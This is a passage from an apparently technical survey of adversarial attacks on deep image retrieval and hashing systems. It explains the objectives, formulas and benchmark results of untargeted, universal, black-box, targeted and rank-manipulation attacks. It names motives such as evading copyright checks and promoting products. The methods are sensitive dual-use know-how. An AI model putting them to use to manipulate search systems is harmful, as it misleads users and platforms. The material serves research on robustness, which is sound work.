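The attack starts with a small α so that every bit contributes to the calculation. If the network outputs 0.1 for one bit and 3 for another, the slopes of the tanh curve at α = 1 are about 0.99 and 0.01, so the attack concentrates on the first bit and barely changes the second. At α = 0.1, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.09, but the second bit's value becomes tanh(0.3), or about 0.29, which is a poor approximation of a code value of 1. Yuan and colleagues, following HAG, hold α at 0.1 for 50 iterations and then raise it in stages to 1 over the next 50.

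Each iteration changes a pixel value by at most 1/255. On NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, one iteration lowered the mAP at 32 bits from 77.47 to 63.90, and ten lowered it to 13.47. Running 1,000 iterations lowered it only slightly further, to 11.88.

### How the three attacks compare

Yuan and colleagues ran all three attacks on FLICKR-25K, a set of 25,000 photographs with 38 possible labels. They used 1,000 of the photographs as queries and computed mAP, as a percentage, over the first 5,000 results. The scores below are for 32-bit codes.

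| Attack | mAP after the attack | mAP with the objective's ideal code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.28 | |
| HAG | 21.68 | 21.54 |
| SDHA | 19.37 | 18.55 |
| SAAT | 14.53 | 14.51 |

The last column shows the mAP from searching the gallery directly with the code each objective aims for, without an image. HAG's mAP is already within 0.14 points of this value, so a better optimiser or a larger budget would hardly help it. Its mAP is higher than SAAT's because of the code it aims for. On MS-COCO, another photograph collection, HAG's altered images at 32 bits did slightly more damage than its ideal code (13.97 against 14.35), so getting closer to that objective would have weakened the attack.

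The budget for SAAT was an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Yuan and colleagues ran HAG and SDHA with the settings from their original papers, so the three attacks in the table did not share one fixed ε. The mean squared errors they measured on FLICKR-25K correspond to a typical change of about 6.8 brightness levels for HAG, 6.6 for SDHA and 5.8 for SAAT. SAAT therefore did the most damage with the smallest changes. Lu and colleagues had instead compared SDHA with earlier attacks at equal damage, and reported that SDHA needed a smaller perturbation.

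Yuan and colleagues also compared HAG with SAAT on three other hashing models, and the two attacks ranked in the same order. The gap was widest on CSQ with a VGG16 network, where mAP on NUS-WIDE fell to 19.89 under HAG and 6.22 under SAAT. None of these attacks fully meets the definition, since at an mAP of 14.53 the system still returns some relevant photographs.

### One perturbation for every query

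HAG, SDHA and SAAT compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses a single pattern δ, with $\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$, intended to disrupt the search when added to almost any query. An attacker can compute δ once and reuse it for every query. The attack targets systems that compare embeddings rather than hash codes.

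They grouped images into clusters by their embeddings and tried three objectives. The point-wise objective treats the clusters as classes and uses a standard attack on a classifier, which pushes the picture out of its own cluster. The pair-wise objective compares an image *k* from the query's own cluster with an image *j* from the farthest cluster, and minimises

$$L(\delta) = \sum \left[\, m + d(f_j, f_i') - d(f_k, f_i') \,\right]_+,$$

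where $f_i'$ is the embedding of the altered query, *m* is a margin and the bracket counts negative values as zero. With a margin of 0.1, a near image at distance 0.3 and a far one at 1.2 give a loss of 1.0. The loss reaches zero once the near image is at least 0.1 farther away than the far one.

The list-wise objective is designed to reverse the whole ranking. It weights each swap of two items by its effect on the ranking score NDCG. Swaps near the top count most because NDCG divides each item's contribution by a number that increases down the ranking, from 1 at rank 1 to 2 at rank 3 and 4 at rank 15.

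Li, Ji and colleagues tested six models on photographs of buildings in Oxford and Paris. On the Oxford set, the point-wise pattern lowered a ResNet101 model's mAP from 86.24 to 68.45, the pair-wise pattern lowered it to 34.81 and the list-wise pattern lowered it to 31.73. Most of the extra drop came from replacing the classifier's objective with one based on relative distances, and ranking the whole list added little. The gap between the point-wise and list-wise patterns was much smaller on the VGG-16 models, averaging about six percentage points.

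They summarised the results as a "dropping rate", the fall in a score divided by its original value. The average for the list-wise pattern ranged from 48% to 68% across the six models. This measure does not show the starting score. On the hardest Oxford queries, an AlexNet model's mAP fell six points, from 10.43 to 4.06, a dropping rate of 61%. The ResNet101 result above has a similar dropping rate, 63%, but is a fall of 54 points. The AlexNet model was already failing on those queries before the attack.

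A pattern built for one model transferred well to another with the same network architecture but poorly to models with different architectures. The pattern for one VGG-16 model had a dropping rate of 60% on the other VGG-16 model, but 19% or less on the ResNet101 and AlexNet models.

Li, Ji and colleagues could not compute mAP in their test on Google Images because they had no list of correct answers. They instead measured the share of images returned for the clean query that were missing from the results for the altered one, which was 62.85%.

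### An empty overlap as the criterion

*QAIR* turns this count into a condition for success. The attacker sees only the top *K* images, without labels or scores, and wins if none of them was in the original top *K*:

$$\mathrm{RList}^K(x) \cap \mathrm{RList}^K(x+\delta) = \emptyset \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Li, Li and colleagues set *K* to 16 and ε to 0.05, or almost 13 brightness levels. Their condition for success, that no old image remains in the list, is much stricter than the count on Google Images. An average loss of 62.85% could mean a success rate of zero, if every altered list kept at least one old image, or 62.85%, if some lists changed completely and others not at all.

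An all-or-nothing condition gives the attacker no sign of progress, so Li, Li and colleagues optimise a graded loss. Each image from the original top 16 that is still in the list adds to the loss in proportion to the product of two weights, one for its old rank and one for its new rank. The weights roughly halve with each rank, and first place carries about half of the total. Their formula gives rank 16 a weight of zero, so the loss can reach zero while an old image remains in last place.

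The attack also needs a direction in which to change the picture. To find one, Li, Li and colleagues train a surrogate model on the order of the target's search results. They collect these results by searching with an arbitrary image, using 10 of the returned images as new queries, and repeating this for three rounds, which takes 1,111 queries in all. For each picture they want to alter, they take a direction from the surrogate, test on the real system whether a small step in that direction reduces the loss, and adjust the picture accordingly.

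*QAIR* was compared on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, with three attacks designed for classifiers. Recall@1 in the table is the share of queries whose first result shows the right species.

| Attack | Recall@1 | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | | |
| OptAttack | 0.08 | 4% | 9,708 |
| Sign-Opt | 0.11 | 0% | 8,833 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.13 | 0% | 10,000 |
| QAIR | 0.16 | 69% | 93 |

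*QAIR* is the weakest of the four attacks by Recall@1. The other three start from an irrelevant picture and gradually make it look more like the query image, so the results are wrong from the beginning and recall is low. However, the remaining difference usually exceeds the perturbation budget ε even after as many as 10,000 queries, and the attempt then counts as a failure. On a set of clothing photographs, where OptAttack met this limit more often, it had a higher success rate than *QAIR* (94.8% against 91.6%), but it needed 3,017 queries on average, compared with 35 for *QAIR*.

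Results can also stay relevant when they share no images with the original results. On CUB-200, 69% of the altered queries returned none of the original top 16 images, but 56% still returned at least one bird of the right species in the top 16. These shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of the altered queries must have returned an entirely new set of images that still included the right species. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that the attack may fail when the gallery holds many relevant images.

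The criteria can disagree in either direction. Suppose a search for a cardinal originally returns four cardinals.

| List after the attack | Old images lost | Empty overlap | First result wrong | Correct images in top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different cardinals | 100% | Yes | No | 4 |
| Three sparrows, then an old cardinal | 75% | No | Yes | 1 |
| A sparrow, then three old cardinals | 25% | No | Yes | 3 |

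The first list would satisfy the design thief if the protected design was among the lost images, but a birdwatcher would notice nothing wrong. The second list is nearly useless to the birdwatcher, but *QAIR* counts it as a failed attack.

Li, Li and colleagues reported a 98% success rate on Bing Visual Search over 1,000 pictures, with 33 queries on average. That figure shows that a commercial system returned entirely different images, but not how many of them were irrelevant.

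### Image-text retrieval in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work attacks models that embed pictures and sentences in a common space, so that a picture can retrieve its caption or a caption its picture. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Cross-Modal Hamming Retrieval*, had already attacked hash codes of this kind. The success criterion has changed along with the task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HQA-VLAttack*, count an attack on picture *v* as successful if its matching caption *t* is absent from the top *k*:

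$$t' \notin F(v', D_t')_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v' - v\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_v,\; d(t', t) \leq \epsilon_t$$

The primes mark altered versions, so this attacker can alter the picture, its caption and all the other captions in the collection $D_t'$. Liu, Xu and colleagues change one word per caption. HAG, SAAT and *QAIR* alter only the query. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that two well-known attacks became much less successful when they could alter pictures but not text. For text-to-image search, its own attack alters every picture in the gallery but not the query.

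Papers often report success at *k* = 1, the easiest condition for the attacker. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) gives results for several values of *k* at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The Co-Attack method, computed on the model ALBEF, succeeded against ALBEF itself (the white-box setting) in 96.65% of cases at *k* = 1 and 93.12% at *k* = 10. When the attack was transferred to another model, TCL, the success rate fell by about half, from 57.33% at *k* = 1 to 37.24% at *k* = 5 and 28.53% at *k* = 10. The criterion can also overstate the damage, because some captions in a collection of about 25,000 will fit a picture they weren't written for, yet still count as wrong.

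"Attack success rate" has no fixed meaning in this work either. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) uses it to mean the relative fall in a model's performance, which was called the "dropping rate" in 2018.

The objectives have developed much as they did from HAG to SAAT. Liu, Xu and colleagues observe that earlier attacks push a picture away from its own caption but, as a side effect, also away from all the others, so the right caption may still come first. Their attack also pulls the picture towards captions that don't match. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, keep the simpler objective of pushing matching pairs apart, but warn that a greater distance on the surrogate does not necessarily carry over to other models. Such attacks usually have three stages. Ren, Zhao and colleagues removed the third, which attacks the text again, and changed how the other two choose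 words. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, this improved transfer at *k* = 1 by 8 to 15% over the best earlier attack.

HAG's original idea is still used in image-to-image search. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes an attacker who wants to stop a system from tracing a picture's source. The attack moves the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original, within an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255. In the examples shown, two of the three models then returned a nearest neighbour with different content, while a model trained for robustness still found a picture of the same kind of scene or object.

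## Targeted attacks on image search (2019–2021)

*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) introduced an attacker who wants a search engine to return particular results. The attacker is a user who wants to know whether anyone has put a private or copyrighted photograph online, but does not want to upload it because the engine may store it. The user instead uploads a different picture, such as a flower, altered so that the engine returns the results the original photograph would have produced.

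### Hiding one query inside another

The private photograph is the target image $x_t$ and the harmless one is the carrier $x_c$. The attack starts from the carrier and adjusts it to minimise

$$L(x) = \ell(x, x_t) + \lambda \|x - x_c\|^2.$$

The simplest version is $\ell(x,x_t) = 1 - h(x)^{\top} h(x_t)$, where *h* is the embedding scaled to length 1. If the altered flower $x$ and the private photograph $x_t$ have the same embedding, the product is 1 and this part of the loss is 0. A system that compares only embeddings then returns identical results for both.

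The second term penalises distance from the carrier but sets no upper limit on it. Its purpose is to keep the private photograph hidden, whereas the ε of the earlier attacks keeps people from noticing that a picture has changed. The altered flower may look damaged as long as it doesn't show the private photograph, because the search engine never receives the original flower for comparison. Tolias and colleagues found "looks unlike the target" hard to express in a formula, so they used "looks like the carrier" instead.

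Most experiments set λ to 0, which removes the penalty. The private photograph would then be a perfect solution, but in practice the search starts at the carrier and settles on a solution much closer to the carrier. The table shows averages over 70 queries from a benchmark of Paris buildings. Its last column shows the mean squared change converted to brightness levels out of 255.

| λ | Similarity to the target's embedding | Mean squared change | Typical change in levels |
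|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0177 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.0083 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.0026 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.0008 | 7 |

The typical image in the first three rows is changed by more than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would allow. The change in the last row might be small enough to fit, but the match with the target is much worse.

The attacker may know the network but not how the search engine processes its output. The networks in these experiments produce a grid of features, one set for each region of the picture, and a pooling step combines the grid into a single embedding. An attacker who doesn't know the pooling step can try to reproduce the target's whole grid, which works for any kind of pooling. But this can make traces of the private photograph visible in the flower, and Tolias and colleagues could also reconstruct the photograph's content from the altered picture's features. The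 attack then retrieves the right results but fails to keep the photograph private. Matching only the histogram of each feature, ignoring where in the picture it occurs, avoided this problem and still worked with several kinds of pooling.

Retrieval was judged by comparing the mAP of the altered picture with that of the target, a private photograph. With the histogram method on AlexNet, the two differed by no more than 1.2 points on any of four benchmarks. On the Oxford buildings, the target scored 26.9 and the altered picture 27.1, which counts as a success because the altered picture did at least as well as the target. However, equal mAP doesn't guarantee that the two pictures retrieve the same list of images.

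Image size was a bigger problem. When the system reduced images to 512 pixels, an attack on ResNet18 fell 20.7 points short of the target's mAP on the Paris set. The perturbation is mostly fine detail, which resizing can alter. Blurring the image during optimisation made the attack rely less on this detail and reduced the shortfall to 11.9 points.

The attack failed when the search engine used a different network from those the images were optimised on. On the Holidays benchmark, images optimised on AlexNet and ResNet18 together had an mAP of 13.1 on VGG16, compared with 85.7 for the real targets. A user who doesn't know which network the engine runs would therefore learn little from such a search.

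### From a target image to a target label

*Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) redefined the attack goal for systems that use hash codes. The attacker now chooses a label and tries to make the system return any images with that label. In the paper's example, a child searches with a cartoon that someone has altered, and the system returns violent pictures.

Formally, given a query *x* and a target label $y_t$, the attacker looks for an altered query $x'$ that makes the hashing model *F* retrieve objects with the label $y_t$. If $X^{(t)}$ is the set of objects with that label, the attack solves

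$$\min_{x'} \; d\left(F(x'), F(X^{(t)})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon,$$

where *d* is the average Hamming distance from the query's code to the codes in the set.

An attacker could instead pick one image with the target label and imitate its code, much as Tolias and colleagues imitate one photograph. The success of this "point-to-point" approach depends on the choice of image. A dog picture that the model handles badly may have a code far from those of other dog pictures, and a query that copies it will retrieve few of them. The new deep hashing targeted attack (DHTA) aims at a code that represents the whole set, called the anchor code.

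To find the anchor code, DHTA takes a majority vote at each position. Suppose the attacker has three pictures of dogs with four-bit codes.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Total distance to the three dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | + | + | − | − | 4 |
| Dog B | + | − | − | + | 4 |
| Dog C | − | + | − | + | 4 |
| Anchor code | + | + | − | + | 3 |

Bits 1, 2 and 4 each have two votes for + and one for −, and all three dogs have − at bit 3. The resulting code matches none of the dogs exactly, but it differs from each in only one bit. A query with Dog A's code would be at distance 0 from Dog A and 2 from each of the others.

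The code chosen by majority vote has the smallest possible total distance. As with the mainstay code of Yuan and colleagues, the attacker can choose each bit separately, and the majority value differs from the fewest codes. In the example, the numbers of dogs whose codes differ from the chosen code at each bit are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Flipping bit 1 would raise its count from 1 to 2, and flipping bit 3 would raise its count from 0 to 3. If the vote is tied, both values give the same total distance, and DHTA picks +.

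This proof covers average distance but not ranking. Suppose the gallery also contains a cat whose code is ++−+, the same as the anchor code. A query with that code returns the cat first and then the three dogs, for an average precision of 0.64 with "dog" as the correct label. A query that copies Dog A's code returns Dog A first, then the cat, then the other two dogs, for an average precision of 0.81. Unlike the vote, the mainstay code takes into account where the other images are.

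After fixing the anchor code, DHTA alters the image using the same smooth approximation as SAAT, but moves the query towards a code instead of away from one. The experiments used nine images per vote, 2,000 optimisation steps and ε = 0.032, slightly more than 8/255. The attacker therefore needs the model's parameters and a few images with the target label.

### Measuring success with t-mAP

*Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* defines targeted mean average precision (t-mAP), which is computed like ordinary mean average precision (mAP) but with the attacker's label in place of the query's true one. If the query is a picture of a cat and the attacker wants dogs, every dog in the results counts as correct, so a higher t-mAP means a stronger attack. Ordinary mAP can't measure a targeted attack because it falls when the correct results disappear, whatever replaces them.

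The researchers altered 100 queries from each collection and gave each query a random target label. They computed t-mAP over the first 1,000 results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where each picture has one label, and over the first 5,000 on NUS-WIDE, where pictures can have several. The results below are percentages for 64-bit codes.

| Query | Measure | ImageNet | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
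| Unaltered | t-mAP | 1.98 | 38.69 |
| With random noise | t-mAP | 2.10 | 38.57 |
| Aimed at one target image | t-mAP | 65.61 | 81.28 |
| DHTA | t-mAP | 82.10 | 88.84 |
| Unaltered | mAP | 70.11 | 81.62 |

On ImageNet, searching with an altered cat image returns a better list of dogs than searching with a real dog image typically would. The same model scores only 70.11 on unaltered queries, and the code it gives an unusual picture may be far from the codes of the rest of its class. DHTA selects a code near the centre of the target class and alters the image to move its code towards that one.

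The point-to-point results fit this explanation. Copying the code of a random dog image should work about as well as searching with a random dog image. On ImageNet, the point-to-point attack's t-mAP was 4 to 7 points below the ordinary mAP at every code length tested. DHTA's t-mAP was above the ordinary mAP with as few as three images in the vote.

The size of this advantage depends on the budget. With 32-bit codes on ImageNet, where the ordinary mAP was 62.70, DHTA's t-mAP rose with ε as follows.

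| ε | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-mAP | 25.39 | 61.32 | 75.06 | 79.01 | 79.17 |

The claim that an altered query outperforms an unaltered one therefore holds from ε = 0.03 upwards but not at 0.02. Raising the budget above 0.04 hardly helps. The budget mattered much less on JHMDB, a collection of short videos, where DHTA's t-mAP was already 51.08 at ε = 0.01, against an ordinary mAP of 42.46.

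DHTA also worked for labels the model had never learned, though less well. When the target labels came from ten ImageNet classes outside the training set, t-mAP with 64-bit codes fell from 82.10 to 52.17. An attacker who downloads a hashing model without its training data can therefore still steer its results towards a new class using nine pictures of that class.

### Why t-mAP needs a baseline

On NUS-WIDE, unaltered queries already had a t-mAP of 36 to 39, depending on the code length. Each picture has several labels, so a search with a photograph of the sea may return many pictures that also show clouds, and these all count as successes if the target label is "clouds". A ranking unrelated to the target would have a t-mAP roughly equal to the share of images that carry the target label. On ImageNet, with 100 classes and one label per picture, that share is about 1%.

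DHTA's t-mAP at 64 bits is higher on NUS-WIDE (88.84) than on ImageNet (82.10), but its gain over the unaltered query is much smaller, at 50 points against 80. On both collections, DHTA achieved about 82% of the possible gain, measured from the unaltered query's t-mAP to 100.

The baseline can also change within a single collection. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, retested DHTA on NUS-WIDE with nearly the same ε as the original experiments, but they used a different hashing model and computed t-mAP over the whole ranking instead of the first 5,000 results. With 32-bit codes, unaltered queries scored 55.67, compared with 36.03 in the original experiments. DHTA scored 75.65, a gain of 20 points, compared with almost 50 originally.

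### Learned target codes

The formal goal of Wang, Zhang and colleagues includes the images that the vote leaves out. The altered query should be close to images relevant to the target label and also far from irrelevant ones:

$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_i d\left(F(x'), F(x_i^{(t)})\right) - \sum_j d\left(F(x'), F(x_j^{(n)})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

Here $x_i^{(t)}$ are the relevant images and $x_j^{(n)}$ the irrelevant ones. Their attack, ProS-GAN, trains a small network to turn a target label into a "prototype code". During training, the small network estimates the probability that a label and an image belong together from the product of their codes, using the formula

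$$P(\text{similar}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h^{\top} b / 2}},$$

where *h* is the network's code for the label and *b* the image's code. If two 32-bit codes agree at half their positions, the product is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If they agree at 20 positions, the product is 8 and the probability rises to 0.98. Training raises the probability for relevant images and lowers it for irrelevant ones.

A second network, the generator, takes a picture and a target label and produces the altered picture in a single pass. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish altered pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator towards natural-looking alterations.

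Wang, Zhang and colleagues also searched directly with the anchor and prototype codes, and Yuan and colleagues later did the same with their own codes. The scores below are for 32-bit codes.

| Query | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 63.49 | 55.67 | 42.67 |
| DHTA | 88.35 | 75.65 | 63.22 |
| Anchor code itself | 88.68 | 78.40 | 64.41 |
| ProS-GAN | 91.10 | 78.25 | 71.65 |
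| Prototype code itself | 92.91 | 81.34 | 71.93 |

On FLICKR-25K and MS-COCO, DHTA scores within about one point of its ideal code, so a larger perturbation budget could add very little. The anchor code limits DHTA, just as the target code limited HAG. The prototype code does better on all three collections, most clearly on MS-COCO.

The two attacks had different perturbation budgets, however. The formal goal of ProS-GAN includes a cap ε, but its generator is trained with a penalty on the squared change, like the loss of Tolias and colleagues. On FLICKR-25K, the typical change was 5.7 brightness levels for ProS-GAN and 2.1 for DHTA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a faster version of DHTA, which takes 100 steps and changes FLICKR-25K pictures by 6.3 levels, slightly more than ProS-GAN. Its t-mAP was still well short of ProS-GAN's, at 88.65 on FLICKR-25K and 64.50 on MS-COCO, so the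 better target code accounts for most of the improvement.

ProS-GAN is also faster once trained. It needs 0.006 seconds per picture, whereas the standard DHTA needed almost 10 on FLICKR-25K. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval*, included the hours of training, divided among the test queries, and found that ProS-GAN took 5.10 seconds per picture and DHTA took 0.59. The generator saves time only for an attacker who plans to alter a great many pictures.

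THA, a targeted attack from 2021, learns a prototype code with a fully connected network. It took 0.13 seconds per image on FLICKR-25K, including the time to learn the code.

### Targeting a model the attacker cannot inspect

All these results are for an attacker who has the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested altered pictures on models other than the ones they were made for. On NUS-WIDE, pictures that DHTA made for a 32-bit AlexNet model had a t-mAP of 55.98 on a 12-bit VGG11 model. Unaltered pictures scored 55.51, so the attack had almost no effect. ProS-GAN scored 64.35 in the same test, almost 9 points above unaltered pictures. The length of the code mattered far less than the network. DHTA pictures made for the 12-bit VGG11 model scored 74.94 on the 32-bit version of the same network.

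Xiao and Wang (2021), in *You See What I Want You to See*, studied this problem with a different attacker, one who plants an altered image in the database, such as an advertisement meant to appear when people search for a certain product. They tested the attack by using the altered image as a query, relying on the symmetry of Hamming distance: if the altered image retrieves a picture of a shoe, then a search with that picture retrieves the altered image.

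They also used a different kind of retrieval and a different success criterion. Their system returns exactly the images within a Hamming distance of 5 from the query. An attack succeeds if the altered image retrieves at least 10 images of the target class, which is under 1% of a typical ImageNet class. The position where the planted image would appear in the results doesn't affect success. The perturbation budget was also generous, with an ℓ∞ limit of 32 brightness levels.

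Even so, fewer than 1% of targeted attacks transferred to an unseen hashing model in the first tests, compared with about 10% for ordinary classifiers. Many altered images landed in a part of the code space with no images nearby, so the unseen model returned no results. This outcome is a failure for the advertiser but a success for someone trying to get a stolen design past a copyright check.

Xiao and Wang found that an attack is more likely to transfer when the original image and the target are already fairly close on the attacker's own model, at a distance of 6 to 18. They called such images "vulnerable pairs". They also found that altered images that still work after random noise is added tend to transfer better, and designed an attack, NAG, that looks for them. They tested it on six networks, transferring from each to the other five.

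| Average success on unseen models | Vulnerable pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.05% | 0.52% |
| NAG | 16.85% | 1.82% |

The choice of pair mattered more than the choice of attack. An advertiser who is content to appear in any popular search can pick vulnerable pairs in advance, using only their own model. For an attacker with a particular image and target, the second column is often the relevant one. NAG's images succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases for both kinds of pair on the models they were made for.

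### Does a targeted attack also remove the right results?

When each picture has only one label, a targeted attack that fills the results of a cat query with dogs also removes every correct result, because a picture labelled "dog" can't also be labelled "cat". On ImageNet with 64-bit codes, DHTA, a targeted attack, lowered the ordinary mAP from 70.11 to 1.70. HAG, which aims only to disrupt the search, lowered it to 2.34.

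When images have several labels, a targeted attack can succeed even though the results are still correct for the original query. Suppose the query shows a beach and the target label is "dog". A photograph of a dog on a beach counts as a success for the attacker and as a correct result for the original query. If all the results were such photographs, both mAP and t-mAP would be 100.

Wang, Bai and colleagues measured mAP after targeted and non-targeted attacks on three collections of this kind. They chose target labels that the query did not have. The scores are for 32-bit codes, and lower values mean more damage.

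| Attack | FLICKR-25K | NUS-WIDE | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.35 | 76.72 | 57.93 |
| *Targeted* | | | |
| One target image | 42.69 | 31.76 | 21.78 |
| DHTA | 32.63 | 26.01 | 19.23 |
| THA | 37.54 | 27.21 | 20.65 |
| ProS-GAN | 76.31 | 34.63 | 53.67 |
| *Non-targeted* | | | |
| HAG | 24.37 | 14.32 | 13.59 |
| SDHA | 19.63 | 15.36 | 12.36 |

Every targeted attack left more correct results than either non-targeted one. DHTA still greatly reduced retrieval accuracy, but on NUS-WIDE the mAP after DHTA was almost twice that after HAG. One possible explanation is that some labels occur together in the same image, so a beach query moved towards "dog" will still retrieve some images of beaches.

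The ProS-GAN scores probably have a different cause. On NUS-WIDE, its remaining mAP was 34.63 with 32-bit codes but 64.43 with 64-bit codes, while DHTA's hardly changed (26.01 and 26.33). Label overlap doesn't depend on code length, so the generator most likely failed to reach its target in some of these runs. The mAP alone can't show whether an attack missed its target or retrieved images carrying both labels. Distinguishing the two requires the t-mAP from the same run and of the unaltered queries.

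## Attacks that raise or lower chosen items (2020–2021)

A seller on a shopping site wants one particular product to rank higher. The seller gains little by filling the results with items of a chosen label, since competitors' products may carry the same label. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) defined attacks with this kind of goal, and Zhou and colleagues extended the work a year later. For these attacks, both papers define success by how far the attacker's chosen item moves up or down the list, rather than by labels.

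### Four goals

The attacker tries to raise or lower a chosen item's rank by altering either an item in the collection (a candidate attack) or the query (a query attack). Zhou and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with product search by photograph.

| | Raise | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate attack | A seller alters the photo of their own product | A seller alters the photo of a rival's product |
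| Query attack | An intermediary alters a shopper's photo to promote certain products | An intermediary alters a shopper's photo to bury certain products |

A candidate attack changes a single item *c* and has to work for a set of queries *Q*. To raise the item, the attacker looks for the perturbation *r* that minimises its total rank over those queries:

$$\min_{r}\; \sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{Rank}_X(q, c + r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \leq \epsilon,\; c + r \in [0,1]^N$$

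Here *X* is the whole collection, rank 1 is the top, and the last condition keeps the *N* pixel values valid. To lower the item, the attacker maximises the same sum. In a query attack, the attacker changes a single query *q* and adds up the ranks of a set of chosen items *C*.

In the sum, moving up one place counts the same anywhere in the ranking. An altered photo that ranks 1st for one query and 201st for another has a total of 202, while one that ranks 90th for both has a total of 180. The second result is therefore better under the formal goal, although a seller would surely rather be first in one of the searches.

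### From ranks to distances

Projected gradient descent can't minimise a rank directly, because a rank is a whole number that stays constant until the item passes another item, then jumps. Suppose a query returns A at distance 0.40, B at 0.50 and C at 0.60, and the attacker wants to raise C. Moving C to 0.55 leaves it in third place, so the rank doesn't show that the change was in the right direction.

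Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the rank with the inequalities that would produce it. C comes first if $d(q,C) < d(q,A)$ and $d(q,C) < d(q,B)$. Each inequality adds a penalty equal to the amount by which it fails, and nothing once it holds:

$$L = \left[d(q,C) - d(q,A)\right]_+ + \left[d(q,C) - d(q,B)\right]_+$$

As before, the brackets count negative values as zero.

| Distance of C | Rank of C | Penalty against A | Penalty against B | Loss |
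|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The move from 0.60 to 0.55 leaves the rank unchanged but lowers the loss by a third, so the attacker has a gradient to follow. To push A to the bottom instead, the attacker reverses the differences. The loss then starts at (0.50 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.30 and reaches zero when A is as far from the query as C.

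The penalties have the same form as the triplet loss, which researchers commonly use to train ranking models. In training, a triplet consists of a query, a relevant item $c_p$ and an irrelevant item $c_n$, and the loss is $[\beta + d(q,c_p) - d(q,c_n)]_+$, where β is a margin by which the relevant item should be closer. For the attack, Zhou and colleagues put the altered item $\tilde{c}$ in the place of the relevant one, drop the margin, and add up the penalties over all queries and all rivals:

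$$L_{CA+}(\tilde{c}) = \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{q \in Q} \max\left(0,\; d(q,\tilde{c}) - d(q,x)\right)$$

With a single query, every remaining penalty shrinks as the item approaches the query. Projected gradient descent keeps only the signs of the gradient, so the attack takes the same steps as one that just moves the item towards the query. With several queries, the inequalities affect the steps. If 500 rivals are ahead of the item for one query and three for another, the first query has far more influence on the next step. The inequalities also affect the steps in a query attack, because altering the query changes its distance to every item.

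### Percentiles and their baselines

Zhou and colleagues report the outcome as a percentile, which is the item's rank divided by the number of items in the collection, times 100. A percentile near 0 is the top of the list, and 100 is the bottom.

For raising attacks, they pair queries and items at random, so the average percentile before the attack is about 50. For lowering attacks, they choose pairs that are already close, on the grounds that an attacker would want to lower something near the top. In a query attack, they draw the items from the top 1% of the query's results, which gives an average of 0.5. In a candidate attack, they draw the queries from the 1% of images nearest to the item. The average is then higher, at about 2, because a query can be among the item's nearest neighbours and still have many other images nearer to it than the item.

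On CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs that *QAIR* also used, a candidate attack on an undefended model lowered such an item to percentile 99.6 for one query. The ℓ∞ limit was 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 common in other attacks on image search. On handwritten digits, Zhou and colleagues lowered the item only to percentile 4.9, even at 8/255. They suggest that image size is one reason, because small changes add up over far more pixel values in a photograph than in a digit.

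Percentiles suit lowering attacks better than raising attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with 10,000 test images, the 2020 experiments raised items from percentile 50 to an average of 1.3 at ε = 0.3, which is 130th place. An attack that moved 99 items to first place and left one in last place would have a similar average, about 1, despite succeeding for almost every item. The share of items that reach the top ten would distinguish that attack from one that leaves every item near 130th place.

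A lowering attack can also succeed with a small change in percentile. A product that drops from 10th to 200th place in a collection of 10,000 moves by less than two percentile points, but few shoppers will see it at its new rank.

### More queries, weaker attacks

Attacking one query is much easier than attacking several. The table shows the 2020 results on Stanford Online Products, a collection of eBay product photographs, at ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The last four columns give the average percentile for different numbers of queries (in candidate attacks) or items (in query attacks).

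| Attack | Before | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, raise | 50 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Candidate, lower | 1.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Query, raise | 50 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 | 25.8 |
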